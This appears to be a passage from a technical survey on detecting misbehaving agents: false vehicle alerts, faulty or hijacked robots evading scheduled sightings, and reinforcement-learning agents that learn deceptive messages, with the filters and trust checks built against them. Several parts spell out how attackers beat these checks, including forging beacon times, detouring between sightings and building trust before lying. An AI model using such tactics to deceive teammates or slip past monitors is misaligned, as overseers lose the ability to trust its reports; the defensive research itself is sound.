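| Far from the crash path | Far from the ordinary path before the site | Real crash, nearer than reported |
| Far from the crash path | Close to the ordinary path before the site | No crash, or a crash the car has already passed |

When the crash is farther ahead than reported, the method relies on the driver staying cautious after finding nothing at the reported site. The last row combines two causes because a driver has no reason to change lanes for a crash that didn't happen or for one that is already behind the car. None of these conclusions shows a motive, since a broken receiver and a liar can both produce a false position.

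Later descriptions differ on whose path the method tracks. Velukar and colleagues say the car that receives the alert monitors its own driver. Ruj, Cavenaghi and colleagues (2011), in *Data-centric Misbehavior Detection in VANETs*, say the method tracks the car that sent the alert. Monitoring the receiving driver fits the application better, because a crashed car normally sends the alert itself and is no longer moving. On that reading, the method is a variation on the consistency check that uses one driver's action to test another car's claim.

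The verdict also comes too late for the driver who supplies it, because the computer has to wait until the car has passed the reported site. The verdict can still go to the authority that withdraws certificates. Van der Heijden and colleagues class the method as "post-event detection" and warn that drivers who keep receiving false alerts may stop accepting the system.

### How often the driver model is wrong

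Ghosh and colleagues found that slight errors in estimating the model's parameters had little effect on performance. Velukar and colleagues also report good performance, but they give no error rates, and their simulated drivers follow the same matrices the checker uses to predict what drivers will do. A small example shows how many errors remain even when the matrices are exactly right.

Suppose a crash blocks lane 1 of a two-lane road and a driver in that lane is four intervals away. In ordinary traffic, this driver has a 10% chance of changing lanes in each interval. If α rises in equal steps from 0.2 to 0.8 over the four intervals, the expected lane numbers on the crash path are 1.28, 1.59, 1.83 and 1.95. Here are three of the sixteen possible paths.

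| Lane in each interval | Deviation from crash path | Probability if there is a crash | Probability if there is no crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 2, 2 | 0.27 | 31.2% | 7.3% |
| 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1.12 | 11.5% | 7.3% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.03 | 2.5% | 65.6% |

If the checker rejects an alert whenever the deviation exceeds 1, it rejects about 18% of true alerts and accepts about 22% of false ones. Raising the threshold to 1.15 reduces the share of true alerts it rejects to 6%, but it then accepts 29% of false ones.

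Most of the false positives at the lower threshold come from drivers who change lanes at the last moment. A late change is 1.6 times as likely with a crash as without one, so a likelihood ratio would count it as weak support for the alert. The squared deviation counts it against the alert because it measures the driver's distance from an average path in lane 1.59, a position no real driver takes.

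How much a driver's behavior reveals also depends on the starting lane. A driver already in lane 2 stays there throughout with probability 81% if there is a crash and 66% if there isn't, a ratio of only 1.24. Staying in lane 2 is the right move in both cases, so it provides almost no evidence about whether there is a crash.

Real drivers deviate from the matrices in ways that a simulation built on those matrices cannot show. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) used drone videos taken after crashes and found that drivers changed lanes more slowly, and entered the new lane at lower speed, than in ordinary lane changes. Drivers in the other lane may refuse to yield even after the change has begun, so a driver who has seen the crash and wants to move over may stay in the blocked lane. Because the matrix M has no term for the other cars, the checker would count this as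 evidence against a true alert.

Drivers also change lanes for reasons unrelated to the alert. Ruj and colleagues give the examples of a car turning right at a crossing and a car changing lanes to prepare for a left turn. If such a driver strays far enough from both expected paths before the reported site, the method would infer a crash nearer than the one reported.

### Driving through one's own road block

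Ruj and colleagues apply the consistency check to the car that sent the alert. In their main example, a car reports a road block and soon afterwards broadcasts a position beyond it. Either there was no road block or the broadcast position is wrong. The driver may have invented the road block to divert traffic and have the lane to themselves.

The receiving car checks an alert in five steps:

1. It verifies the signature, checks that the alert is recent, and checks that the sender is nearer to it than the reported event is.
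2. It tests whether the sender's stated position fits the time the message took to arrive.
3. It then listens for a set period to the sender's beacons, the routine messages in which every car broadcasts its position, and tests each of those positions in the same way.
4. It looks up the type of alert in a table of actions that would contradict it.
5. If the sender's movement doesn't contradict the alert, it acts on the alert and passes it on. If it does, the receiver discards the alert, broadcasts its negation and reports the sender to a roadside unit, which compares the report with its own observations.

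The table reduces a cooperative policy to a list of forbidden actions. In these examples, d is a safe distance, which Ruj and colleagues suggest setting at 100 metres.

| Alert | Action that contradicts it |
|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Travelling more than d |
| Crash | Travelling more than d without changing lane |
| Hazard on the road | Travelling more than d on the same route |
| Lane change | Staying in the same lane |

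The suggested value of d makes the braking test too lenient. Ruj and colleagues derive it from a car that slows from 80 to 20 kilometres per hour over two seconds. That car covers about 28 metres if it slows at a steady rate. A car that reported emergency braking but continued at 80 would cover about 44 metres in the same time, which is still under the limit, so it would pass. The limit would have to lie between these two distances and depend on the car's speed and the time elapsed.

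The rule may instead be too strict for road hazards. It would flag an honest driver who reports debris, steers round it and travels more than 100 metres further on the same route. It would also miss a liar who was going to turn off anyway, because turning off appears to confirm the alert.

Ruj and colleagues describe how two drivers could exploit this check. One wants to turn right, and the other plans to go left. The second driver warns of a hazard on the road to the right and then turns left as planned. The cars behind detect an action that matches the claim and may avoid the right-hand road, leaving it clear for the first driver. The check misses the lie because the second driver acts as an honest driver would, without having to change route. Ruj and colleagues compare their scheme with others by its features and the number of messages it requires, but report no detection rates.

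### Forging a position to match the lie

The check relies on the sender's own beacons to show where the sender went. Ruj and colleagues criticize the earlier crash-alert method for assuming that malicious cars report their positions truthfully. This objection is serious if the method tracks the sender, but much less so if each car monitors its own driver, because the car can then determine its lane with its own sensors.

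Their own defence uses the travel time of radio signals. If a car sends a beacon at time t₁ and the receiver gets it at t₂, then

t₂ = t₁ + distance / c

where c is the speed of light. A car that states a false position also has to state a false sending time to keep the equation true. Ruj and colleagues argue that it cannot calculate this time accurately because it doesn't know its exact distance from the receiver.

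On a straight road, however, it doesn't need to know that distance. Suppose a car has driven past its invented road block but claims to be 100 metres farther back, as if it had stopped in front of the block. It only has to state a sending time a third of a microsecond later than the true one. This deceives every car behind both the true and false positions, because the false position is 100 metres closer to all of them. A car or roadside unit farther ahead would notice a discrepancy if it could measure time precisely enough.

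A lie about the lane is even harder to detect. If a receiver is 100 metres directly behind a car, moving the car 3.5 metres sideways into the next lane adds only 6 centimetres to the distance between them, which light covers in 0.2 nanoseconds. Van der Heijden and colleagues add that the equation doesn't allow for errors in satellite positioning, delays in sending a message or imperfectly synchronized clocks. A clock error of one microsecond corresponds to a distance error of 300 metres.

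Ruj and colleagues acknowledge that a receiver equally far from the true and false positions won't detect the lie, and must rely on another car or a roadside unit to do so. They also acknowledge that an honest car can seem to report a false position when it makes a U-turn or drives round a looped flyover.

### Fines instead of exclusion

When the roadside unit concludes from the evidence that an alert was false, it reports the sender to the authority, which fines the driver instead of withdrawing the car's certificates. Ruj and colleagues assume that most liars are ordinary drivers who occasionally want a clear road and otherwise send useful information, which would be lost if they were excluded. Each car also uses many temporary pseudonyms to protect its privacy, so excluding cars would require the authority to send every other car a long list of withdrawn certificates. The fine depends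 on how much harm the false alert could do, and only drivers with many violations face exclusion.

This policy makes it unnecessary to distinguish faults from deception before acting. It also fines owners of cars with broken sensors, which Ruj and colleagues accept because they hold owners responsible for maintaining their sensors. Whether fines deter deliberate lies depends on the detection rate. If the scheme catches one false alert in five, the fine has to exceed five times what the driver gains from each lie. The check would not catch the pair of drivers at the junction, so fines would not deter them.

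A car that changed its pseudonym immediately after an alert would break the link between its claim and its next move, so Ruj and colleagues require cars to keep the same pseudonym for a while after sending an alert. If the receiver gets no further beacon in that period, it treats the silence as a violation and reports the sender. Van der Heijden and colleagues object that an attacker with even limited ability to jam radio signals could use the rule to incriminate honest cars.

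### Confirmation from other cars

Messages from other cars can compensate for some of the variation between drivers. After a real crash, cars near the site brake or stop and send slow-vehicle or stopped-vehicle warnings. A receiver can use these "secondary alerts" to test the original crash alert, the "primary alert". Secondary alerts may arrive before the receiver reaches the site, and they still provide evidence if one driver turns off or changes lanes late.

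Suppose a nearby car sends a slow-vehicle warning with probability 0.6 if there has been a crash and 0.1 if there hasn't. Each warning then has a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of the crash. If the receiver first gives the crash alert a 50% chance of being true, independent warnings from two such cars would raise the probability of a crash to about 97%. But ordinary congestion can slow both cars at once, and then the second warning adds little to the first.

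A false alert can also produce its own confirmation. Van der Heijden and colleagues describe how drivers may slow down as they approach a traffic jam that an attacker has invented, and perhaps create a real one. A receiver would then get honest secondary alerts caused by the false one. An attacker using several identities could also forge enough secondary alerts to look like a queue of stopped cars. Ruj and colleagues avoid this attack by not judging an alert by the number of cars that repeat it.

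### Driver reactions in later work

Few methods for detecting vehicle misbehaviour seem to have checked alerts against driver reactions. In their survey, van der Heijden and colleagues list the method of Ghosh and colleagues as the only example in its category, but note that Ruj and colleagues also use later beacons to test an alert. Other approaches check whether a reported movement is physically possible, or compare what several cars detect where their sensors' views overlap. These approaches can find a false position without a model of how people respond to a crash.

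Sarker and Shen (2019) still use this idea. To check an alert, they predict the driving state (speed, acceleration, brake status and steering angle) of the car that sent it and compare the prediction with the state the car reports. This captures the driver's reaction in more detail than a lane number does, but a dishonest sender that controls its own messages can still falsify the reported state.

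Recent research also offers better driver models. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* trains a model to predict drivers' paths around a crash, in order to assess collision risk rather than test alerts. A checker could use such predictions in place of the matrix M, but it would still need their error rate for drivers who receive false alerts. Suitable test data may be scarce. Khan, Ta and colleagues argue in *Context-Aware Intrusion Detection in Vehicular Communication Networks* that existing datasets for detecting attacks on vehicle networks lack realistic movement.

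Van der Heijden and colleagues expect automated driving to make checks based on later behaviour more practical, because correct behaviour is easier to define for an automated car than for a human driver. If the checker has the car's control program, it can compute the expected action instead of estimating it from other people's driving.

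## Robots that simulate or deliberately meet their teammates, 2014 to 2024

Robots can often predict what a teammate should do, because members of a team run the same control program or can carry copies of each other's. A robot can run a teammate's program in a simulator, starting from where it last saw the teammate, and compare the predicted movement with the real one. Engineers first used this approach to find broken robots. Hijacked robots are harder to catch because they can choose when to misbehave, so researchers began to plan where and when teammates would see each other.

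### Faults that spread through a swarm

A robot swarm consists of many simple robots that work without central control. *Run-time Detection of Faults in Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Millard, Timmis and Winfield, 2014) cites earlier work that found that a swarm largely tolerates the loss of a few robots that stop completely, but not robots that fail partially, for example with a weak motor. Engineers had long assumed that losing a few robots would matter little. With partial failures, reliability drops quickly as the swarm grows, so adding robots doesn't help. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) attributes the harm to partly failed robots that still influence the others.

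Partial failures are also harder to notice. In one earlier scheme, modelled on fireflies, robots flash in sync and treat a neighbour that stops flashing as dead, but a robot with a weak motor can keep flashing. Monitoring its speed isn't enough to identify the fault either, because a healthy robot sometimes has a good reason to stop. A simulation that runs the robot's control program can predict these legitimate stops, because the program contains the reasons for them.

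### Running a teammate's program

Millard and colleagues tested the prediction step on one real robot, with motion-capture cameras in place of a watching teammate. The robot was an e-puck, which is small and two-wheeled, in a circular arena 800 mm across. It drove straight at 26 mm per second until its infrared sensors detected the wall, then turned away. Its program had no memory, because an observer who sees only a robot's current position can't tell what the robot remembers. To create a fault, they slowed the left wheel so that the robot veered gently left.

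The checker placed a simulated robot at the real one's position and ran the program 100 times, with random noise in the sensors and motors. It averaged the end points and flagged the real robot if it finished more than a set distance from that average. This test needs only a model of healthy behaviour, so the designer doesn't have to list every possible fault. Millard and colleagues assume that any fault too slight to make a robot differ detectably from the healthy prediction is harmless.

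The simulation was accurate in open space but not at the wall. Its infrared readings depended only on distance, whereas real readings also depend on the angle and on how much of the beam the wall reflects. A small error in the reading changes where the robot turns, and the error in its predicted position grows as it drives.

They recorded 15 runs with a healthy robot and 15 with the slow wheel, all from the same starting position. At first the checker detected none of the faulty runs, but after 7 seconds it detected all of them. At about 9 seconds the healthy robot reached the wall and turned across the faulty robot's path, so the two were briefly in similar places and the detection rate fell. Soon after, the healthy robot began to leave the predicted area and the false positive rate rose.

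### When to restart and where to set the threshold

Restarting the simulation from the robot's measured position removes the accumulated error, but also the accumulated evidence of a fault. A robot with one slow wheel drives in a curve, and its sideways distance from the straight path grows roughly with the square of the time. If it is 57 mm off course after 10 seconds, it was about 14 mm off after 5.

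Millard and colleagues compared three intervals between restarts of the simulation. At 5 seconds, the detector did much better than chance, but the faulty robot had too little time to diverge from the path predicted for a healthy one. At 10 seconds, the detector was almost perfect. At 15 seconds, it did much worse because errors built up after the robot turned at a wall. The robot could cross the arena in about half a minute, so long intervals often included a turn. The best interval would probably be longer in a larger space, and it could also change with a different fault.

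The threshold involves a similar trade-off. In a longer run, the left wheel slowed down after 60 seconds. A threshold of 40 mm would have given the highest detection rate, but the healthy robot also exceeded it whenever the simulation mispredicted a turn. Millard and colleagues therefore took a moving average of the distances, which flattened these brief peaks but delays the alarm and may hide an intermittent fault. With averaging, a threshold of 57 mm gave the highest detection rate possible without false positives. They chose and scored this threshold on the same data, from one robot with one fault, so a new robot could well produce false positives.

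Millard's later thesis (2016) extends the method to robots that simulate their neighbours and detect faults in one another. A robot in a swarm has to predict the behaviour of neighbours that react to each other as well as to walls, without a motion-capture system. Tarapore, Timmis and Christensen (2019) note in *Fault Detection in a Swarm of Physical Robots* that most studies of swarm faults were done entirely in simulation and covered a single type of fault or a specific task.

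### Checking a broadcast against the radio signal

Khadidos, Crowder and Chappell (2015), in *Exogenous Fault Detection and Recovery for Swarm Robotics*, have robots broadcast their sensor and motion readings so that neighbours can check them. Khadidos (2017), in *Exogenous Fault Detection And Recovery Solutions in Swarm Robotics*, includes the robot's coordinates in these readings. A neighbour calculates its distance from the sender once from the coordinates and once from the radio signal strength. If the two distances disagree, the neighbour suspects a fault and alerts the swarm, which shuts the sender down and either pushes it out of the way or uses it as a radio relay.

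The method covers faults in the navigation device, the compass and the motors. Khadidos tested it on simulated e-pucks, with three failures in a foraging swarm of ten robots and four or six failures in a swarm of twelve that loaded and collected containers. He reports that it detected the failed robots quickly.

Suppose a faulty navigation device places a robot 2 metres from its neighbour when the real distance is 1 metre. In open space, the neighbour receives a signal four times as strong as it would at 2 metres, so the error is easy to detect. But an obstacle that halves the signal of a healthy robot makes it seem 41% farther away, so a strict threshold would produce false positives. A single neighbour also can't detect a wrong position that happens to be at the right distance, though a second neighbour in a different place usually could.

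### Keeping the appointments and leaving the route between them

The check in the arena briefly missed the slow wheel when the faulty robot's path crossed the healthy one's, even though the wheel is slow whether or not a teammate is watching. A hijacked robot can create such crossings on purpose by being in the right place whenever a teammate looks.

*Resilience of Multi-Robot Systems to Physical Masquerade Attacks* (Wardega, Tron and Li, 2019) studies these attacks on factory floors where a central controller plans every robot's route. The plan gives each robot's position at every step and serves as the team's cooperative policy. A hijacked robot can claim to be where the plan puts it. To catch it, the controller also collects sightings from the other robots and compares them with those the plan implies.

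The attacker controls one robot and knows the whole timetable. It looks for a different route with these properties:

- The route begins at the robot's normal starting position and uses only moves that a normal robot can make.
- It enters a forbidden place at some step.
- It avoids obstacles and collisions with other robots.
- Every other robot sees the hijacked robot exactly when the timetable says it should, and at no other time.

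The unseen parts of the floor provide cover for the attacker, as the hidden road did for a driver on the highway, but the attacker can also study the timetable and choose when to act.

Wardega and colleagues tested plans from ordinary route planners, which minimize travel without considering security. On random 8 × 8 grids with three to eleven robots that could see each other only from adjacent squares, 89% to 98% of plans allowed an attack, depending on the number of robots. On larger grids with obstacles, 94% to 100% did. Of 120 plans for robots that moved freely in open space, 117 were vulnerable. Crowded plans tended to be safer because the robots saw each other more often.

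### A meeting halfway

The remedy is to plan the robots' routes together with their sightings of each other. Boston University's *Modeling physical masquerade attacks* (2025) gives an example in which two robots must see each other in the middle of their routes, so neither has time to reach the forbidden square.

The effect is easy to work through on a smaller grid, five squares wide and three high. Squares are labelled (column, row), and square S, at (2,2), is forbidden. Robot A must go from (1,1) to (3,3), and robot B from (4,3) to (5,2). Cameras watch the starting squares and the destinations. Elsewhere, a robot is visible only to a robot in a square that shares a side with its own.

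| Step | A's planned route | A's detour | B's direct route | B's route with a meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1,1) | (1,1) | (4,3) | (4,3) |
| 1 | (2,1) | (2,1) | (5,3) | (4,2) |
| 2 | (3,1) | (2,2), which is S | (5,2) | (4,1) |
| 3 | (3,2) | (3,2) | (5,2) | (5,1) |
| 4 | (3,3) | (3,3) | (5,2) | (5,2) |

If B takes its direct route, A can visit S and still arrive on time. The detour differs from the plan at a single step, when no camera or robot is close enough to see A. If B instead goes to (4,1), it expects to see A at (3,1) at step 2. A then needs its first two moves to reach the meeting and its last two to reach its destination, so it cannot visit S.

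A general rule lies behind this. Between a sighting at square p and the next one at square q, a robot can visit a forbidden square s only if

distance(p, s) + distance(s, q) ≤ number of steps between the sightings

Without the meeting, the two distances for S add up to 2 + 2 = 4, and A has four steps. With the meeting, the distances still add up to 4 on each half of the route, but A has only two steps for each half.

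The meeting doubles B's route from two moves to four and raises the team's total from six to eight, but the last robot still finishes at step 4. The extra distance would be greater if the robots worked farther apart. Wardega and colleagues found that robots with destinations in different rooms had to travel together for long distances. They allowed their secure plans up to five more steps than the ordinary plans and left systematic measurement of the extra distance to future work.

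Delays create another problem. A needs four steps for the second half of its route to reach S. It has only three if the controller accepts arrivals up to one step late, but four if the controller accepts a delay of two steps. A strict timetable prevents this, but then the controller raises an alarm whenever an honest robot runs late, perhaps because of a slow wheel.

### Finding a secure plan

For each possible plan, a planner has to rule out every possible attack by every robot. Wardega and colleagues gave this problem to a logic solver with a two-hour limit. They tried 50 cases for each combination of grid size, robots and obstacles.

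| Grid | Robots | Obstacles | Ordinary plan already safe | Secure plan found | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 36 | 2 |
| 10 × 10 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 20 | 24 |
| 10 × 10 | 3 | 15 | 3 | 16 | 31 |
| 10 × 10 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 11 | 34 |
| 15 × 15 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 7 | 43 |

The solver secured nearly all the vulnerable plans on the smallest grid but only 7 of 50 on the largest. Secure plans may still exist for the cases where the solver ran out of time, but a warehouse with a hundred robots would need a faster method.

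The guarantee also covers only one hijacked robot. If A and B were both hijacked, B could report the expected meeting while A visited S. *Masquerade Attack Detection Through Observation Planning for Multi-Robot Systems* (Wardega, Tron and Li, 2019) leaves such collusion to future work and suggests that the defence will probably need some form of consensus among robots. Even when only one robot is at fault, a missed meeting doesn't show which one. If B reports that A didn't appear, A may have left its route, or B may be lying or have a broken camera.

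### How far a robot can stray in open space

Yang and Tron (2024), in *Enhancing Security in Multi-Robot Systems through Co-Observation Planning, Reachability Analysis*, extend the method to robots that can move in any direction. The grid rule carries over, with straight-line distance in place of the number of moves. The places that a robot could visit between two sightings then form an ellipse with the sightings at its foci. If the robot has a top speed v and the sightings are a distance D and a time t apart, it can stray sideways from the midpoint by up to

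½ √((vt)² − D²)

For two sightings 3 metres apart and a top speed of half a metre per step, this gives the following limits.

| Steps between sightings | Farthest the robot can stray at the midpoint |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0 m |
| 8 | 1.3 m |
| 10 | 2.0 m |
| 12 | 2.6 m |

With six steps, the robot must drive straight at full speed. Two extra steps let it reach a place more than a metre away. Yang and Tron's planner adjusts the routes and meeting places until none of these ellipses touches a forbidden zone.

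They tested the planner on three robots that had to map a 10-by-10-metre area in 20 steps, with one obstacle and two forbidden zones. The planner found no secure plan until they added a fixed checkpoint, such as a security camera, for one robot to visit at step 8. The resulting plan was secure but left the top left corner unexplored.

Yang and Tron propose adding robots instead of lengthening routes to avoid this loss. Each route gets a small team, and at least one member follows the route that suits the task best. The spare members cross to other routes when a sighting is due there. Their crossings must also satisfy the ellipse rule, because an attacker could hijack a spare robot too. The planner searches for the smallest number of spares that secures every route. *Distributed Online Task Assignment via Inexact ADMM for unplanned online tasks* (2025) keeps the ellipse rule for teams that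 receive new tasks during a mission.

### Hiding the timetable

The attacks so far work only if the hijacked robot knows when its teammates will see it. In *HoLA Robots*, Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues (2023) take away some of that knowledge. Their controller uses an ordinary plan with no special meetings, collects all sightings, and announces only as many future steps as it safely can.

Suppose that B takes its direct route in the grid example and the controller announces one step at a time. At step 1, A learns only that it is due at (3,1) next and B at (5,2). The plan might then send A to (4,1) and B to (5,1), where B would expect to see A. If A had gone to S at step 2, it couldn't reach (4,1) in time. A "stealthy" attacker, which leaves its route only when it is certain to escape detection, would therefore stay on its route. A "bold" attacker would take the risk, and here it would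 succeed, because the actual plan never brings B close enough to notice.

Before making each announcement, the controller checks whether the announcement would give an attacker a chance to act undetected. It treats each robot in turn as hijacked and assumes the others may move in any way consistent with the announcement. It finds the earliest moment when another robot might see the suspect, then searches for a route through a forbidden place that would go unnoticed until then. If it finds one, it announces fewer steps. The check may reject some safe announcements, but it never approves an unsafe one. With 100 robots, the check took about two minutes on average, which is far more practical than searching for a fully attack-proof plan.

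The guarantee applies to stealthy attackers, including several at once if they can't coordinate. Wardega and colleagues simulated bold attackers on 32 × 32 grids with about 200 obstacles and 10 to 100 robots. When the controller relied on the robots' own position reports, it missed almost all intrusions into forbidden places. With sightings and limited announcements, it missed 22% of them in the most crowded grids.

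They also tested the two parts of the defence separately.

| Steps announced in advance | Intrusions missed without sightings | Intrusions missed with sightings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 16% |
| More than 25 | about 94% | about 64% |

Sightings are much less effective when the attacker knows the timetable far in advance, because it can plan around them. The controller treats any failed move, missing sighting or unexpected sighting as an anomaly, but Wardega and colleagues don't report how often ordinary delays by honest robots would cause false positives.

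Bold attackers reached the forbidden place far more often when they went unseen for longer. They reached it in fewer than 10% of simulations when they never went 15 steps without being seen, but in about 70% when the gaps between sightings were 40 steps. Crowding may account for part of this difference, since a crowded grid also leaves less room for a detour. The controller's check against stealthy attackers approved every scenario in which another robot could see the suspect at least once every 10 steps, but only 81% of those with the longest gaps.

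A longer interval gives a fault such as the slow wheel time to produce a visible error, so Millard and colleagues did better with 10 seconds than with 5, but it also gives a hijacked robot time to leave its route and return. In both cases, the check is limited by when and where somebody sees the robot. Even an accurate copy of the robot's program or timetable cannot expose a detour that leaves every sighting unchanged, which is one instance of the general proof about imitation. Wardega and colleagues acknowledge that a bold attacker will always escape their defence in some situations, such as when it starts close to the forbidden place and far from every other robot.

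## Learned policies and the check of message against action, 2020 to 2024

A factory timetable gives every robot's position at every step, so a controller only has to look up where a robot should be. Teams that learn by trial and error have no such timetable. Their cooperative policy is a neural network, and the same network usually writes their messages in its own numerical code. In 2020, researchers found that an agent could learn to exploit this kind of channel without being told to lie. An early defence compared the agents' messages with one another. A later one had agents send readable observations and checked each one against the sender's next move.

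### Learning to mislead

In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained simulated agents on a grid. Each agent's network compresses what the agent sees into a vector and sends it to the agents within range. A graph neural network combines the vectors an agent receives, and the final layers choose its move. They first trained the team to maximize its total score. They then froze the team's network, replaced one member with a self-interested agent, and trained that agent to maximize its own score.

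Training adjusted the newcomer's messages as well as its moves, accounting for how changes in the messages would alter the other agents' moves. It therefore reinforced any message that led the others to leave more points for the newcomer, although lying itself earned no reward.

There were three tasks:

- **Coverage.** Six agents on a 24 × 24 grid with obstacles earn a point for each square that no agent has visited before.
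- **Split coverage.** Six agents start in the left half of a grid, pass through a single gap, and earn points only for squares in the right half.
- **Path planning.** Sixteen agents on a 12 × 12 grid laid out like a warehouse earn a point for each step they spend on their own goal square. Two agents can't occupy the same square, and they don't see each other's positions, so they have to communicate.

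The table gives the average score per agent.

| Task | Agents | All cooperative | Self-interested agent can't send messages | Self-interested agent sends messages | After the team retrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Team | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| | Self-interested | – | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Split coverage | Team | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| | Self-interested | – | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
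| Path planning | Team | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |
| | Self-interested | – | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

A self-interested agent that couldn't send messages lowered its teammates' scores by 4% to 13%. One that could send messages lowered their scores by 32% in coverage, 34% in split coverage and 69% in path planning, and more than doubled its own score in each task. The teammates would have done better without a communication channel. Fully cooperative teams that never communicated scored 63.2, 38.9 and 22.4 in the three tasks, respectively.

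Blumenkamp and Prorok trained an interpreter network to reconstruct a cooperative agent's observation from its message. When they applied it to the self-interested agent's messages, it produced maps that didn't match what that agent saw. This alone could mean that the self-interested agent had developed a different code. A second interpreter provided stronger evidence. It read the teammates' networks after they had combined the incoming messages, and showed that their estimates of which squares the team had covered were now wrong.

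The self-interested agent's lying depended on competition. When Blumenkamp and Prorok put it alone in one half of a divided grid and left the communication links intact, its ability to send messages made no difference to either side's score. They stress that such an agent disregards the others' rewards but is not hostile by design. It still counts as deceptive in the sense used here, because training selected its messages for their effect on its teammates.

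The last column shows that the team recovered most of its losses after further training with the lying, self-interested agent. But that agent did not learn during this training. Blumenkamp and Prorok left the case where both sides keep learning to future work. A team in the field also may not have time to retrain.

### Comparing messages with one another

Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*, look for lies by comparing messages sent at the same moment. Nearby agents see related parts of the world, so their messages should agree. To learn how closely these messages normally agree, they train a Gaussian process on honest agents. This is a statistical model of how closely two quantities should agree given the distance between them.

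The receiver considers three explanations for each message: the sender is telling the truth, it is describing a plausible scene unrelated to its surroundings, or it is describing a scene that would hardly ever occur. The receiver then uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability that the sender is truthful, and weights the message by that probability.

Mitchell and colleagues tested the filter on the coverage task against liars with different levels of knowledge about the filter. A "naive" liar had learned to mislead a team without a filter, while an "omniscient" liar had trained against the filter.

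| Team of six | Area covered after 58 steps |
|---|---|
| All cooperative, with filter | 70.4% |
| All cooperative, no communication | 45.9% |
| One naive liar, no filter | 44.5% |
| One naive liar, with filter | 64.9% |
| One omniscient liar, with filter | 56.5% |

Without the filter, one naive liar cancelled the whole benefit of communication. The filter restored most of it, and Mitchell and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to the liar's poor contribution to the shared task rather than to its messages. The omniscient liar did more damage because it could find false messages that still fitted the others. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a filter that leaves honest teams almost undisturbed can't reliably stop every such liar, since a capable one can make its messages as similar to honest ones as it needs.

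The filter also depends on overlapping views. If only one robot can see whether a corridor is blocked, the receiver has no related message to compare with that robot's report. Mitchell and colleagues deliberately ignored senders' actions and earlier messages. As one possible extension, they proposed checking other agents' behaviour against their claimed observations, since the cooperative policy is known. They expected this to leave an omniscient liar with substantially fewer strategies.

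### What the checker would have done

Piazza and Behzadan built a check of this kind in 2023. They call it a Theory of Mind approach, after the psychologists' term for reasoning about what others know or intend.

The check relies on two networks that come out of the same training. The policy network chooses moves. The critic estimates how much future reward each move will bring, and developers normally discard it once training is over. Here each agent keeps a copy. After receiving a claim m and seeing the sender's next action a, the checker proceeds as follows:

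1. It uses the critic to estimate the value V of every possible move, as if m were true.
2. It calculates how much value the teammate gave up by choosing a:

   gap = max V(m, a′) − V(m, a)

The maximum covers all possible moves a′. If the gap is no greater than a threshold ρ, the agent adds one to the teammate's count of consistent actions, C. Otherwise, it adds one to the count of inconsistent actions, I. The agent then runs its own policy network on m. If the network chooses exactly the move that the teammate made, trust rises by s × C/t. If not, trust falls by s × I/t. Here t is the current step and s is a multiplier that sets the size of the changes.

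Trust starts at 1 and is the probability that the checker will rely on the teammate's messages. Piazza and Behzadan compare it to a credit history. They considered having the agents pool their judgements, but preferred that each agent judge for itself and depend less on outside input.

The record lasts for only one episode, so a liar begins each new episode fully trusted. Its first message also always gets through, because the checker cannot test a claim until the sender has moved.

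### Three rounds with invented numbers

All numbers in the following example are invented. The threshold ρ is 0.2, the multiplier s is 0.3, and trust cannot exceed 1. The first judgement comes at step 2, after the teammate has sent one message and made one move.

| Step | Policy's move | Teammate's move | Gap | C | I | Change in trust | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Left (value 5.0) | Left (5.0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | +0.3 × 1/2 = +0.15 | 1 (at the limit) |
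| 3 | Up (4.0) | Right (2.5) | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.3 × 1/3 = −0.10 | 0.90 |
| 4 | Left (3.0) | Up (2.9) | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | −0.3 × 1/4 = −0.075 | 0.825 |

In the third round, the checker counts the teammate's move as consistent because it was almost as good as the best one. Trust falls anyway because the move wasn't exactly the one the policy would have chosen. A teammate with no inconsistent actions on record would have lost no trust, since I would be 0, but the one in the example loses trust again because of its earlier mismatch. If ρ also determined the direction of the change, the two parts of the algorithm would not conflict, and trust would have returned to 1.

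Piazza and Behzadan set the multiplier to 3.7 in their experiment and specify no limits on trust. With that multiplier, the single mismatch at step 3 would reduce trust by 1.23, from full trust to below zero.

If trust has to stay between 0 and 1, a multiplier this large makes an agent's past record almost irrelevant. Once the consistent and inconsistent counts both exceed about 27% of the steps, every match raises trust to 1 and every mismatch lowers it to 0, so trust depends only on the latest move. If trust has no limits, the record matters too much. An agent that matched on its first 20 judged moves would have a trust value of about 65, and it would take 40 mismatches in a row to bring that below zero. A deceptive agent could therefore build up trust by reporting honestly, then lie many times before its trust became negative.

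A checker that multiplied likelihood ratios would not need a step size, because the probabilities determine how much each move counts. It would still need an upper limit on trust, or a prior that allows for agents changing sides, to catch a teammate that an attacker hijacks halfway through an episode.

### The coverage experiment

Piazza and Behzadan tested the check on the coverage task, using Blumenkamp and Prorok's published code. They changed the agents to always take the most probable move, which makes an exact match reasonable to expect. Training had three stages of 6 million steps each. The cooperative team learned first, then the self-interested agent learned beside the frozen team, and finally the team adapted to the frozen self-interested agent. They trained with five agents and evaluated with four, one self-interested and three cooperative.

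They compared the check with no defence and with a message filter trained on the cooperative agents' normal messages. They report the results as curves rather than numbers. Before the team adapted, the check and the filter gave similar coverage. After the team adapted, the filter became ineffective, while the check worked as well as before.

They attribute this to a change in the team's messages during the last stage of training. A filter trained on the old messages may treat the new ones as suspicious, even when they are true. The check tests whether a move follows from a readable observation, so it doesn't depend on how the team encodes its other messages, but the checker does need a copy of the new policy.

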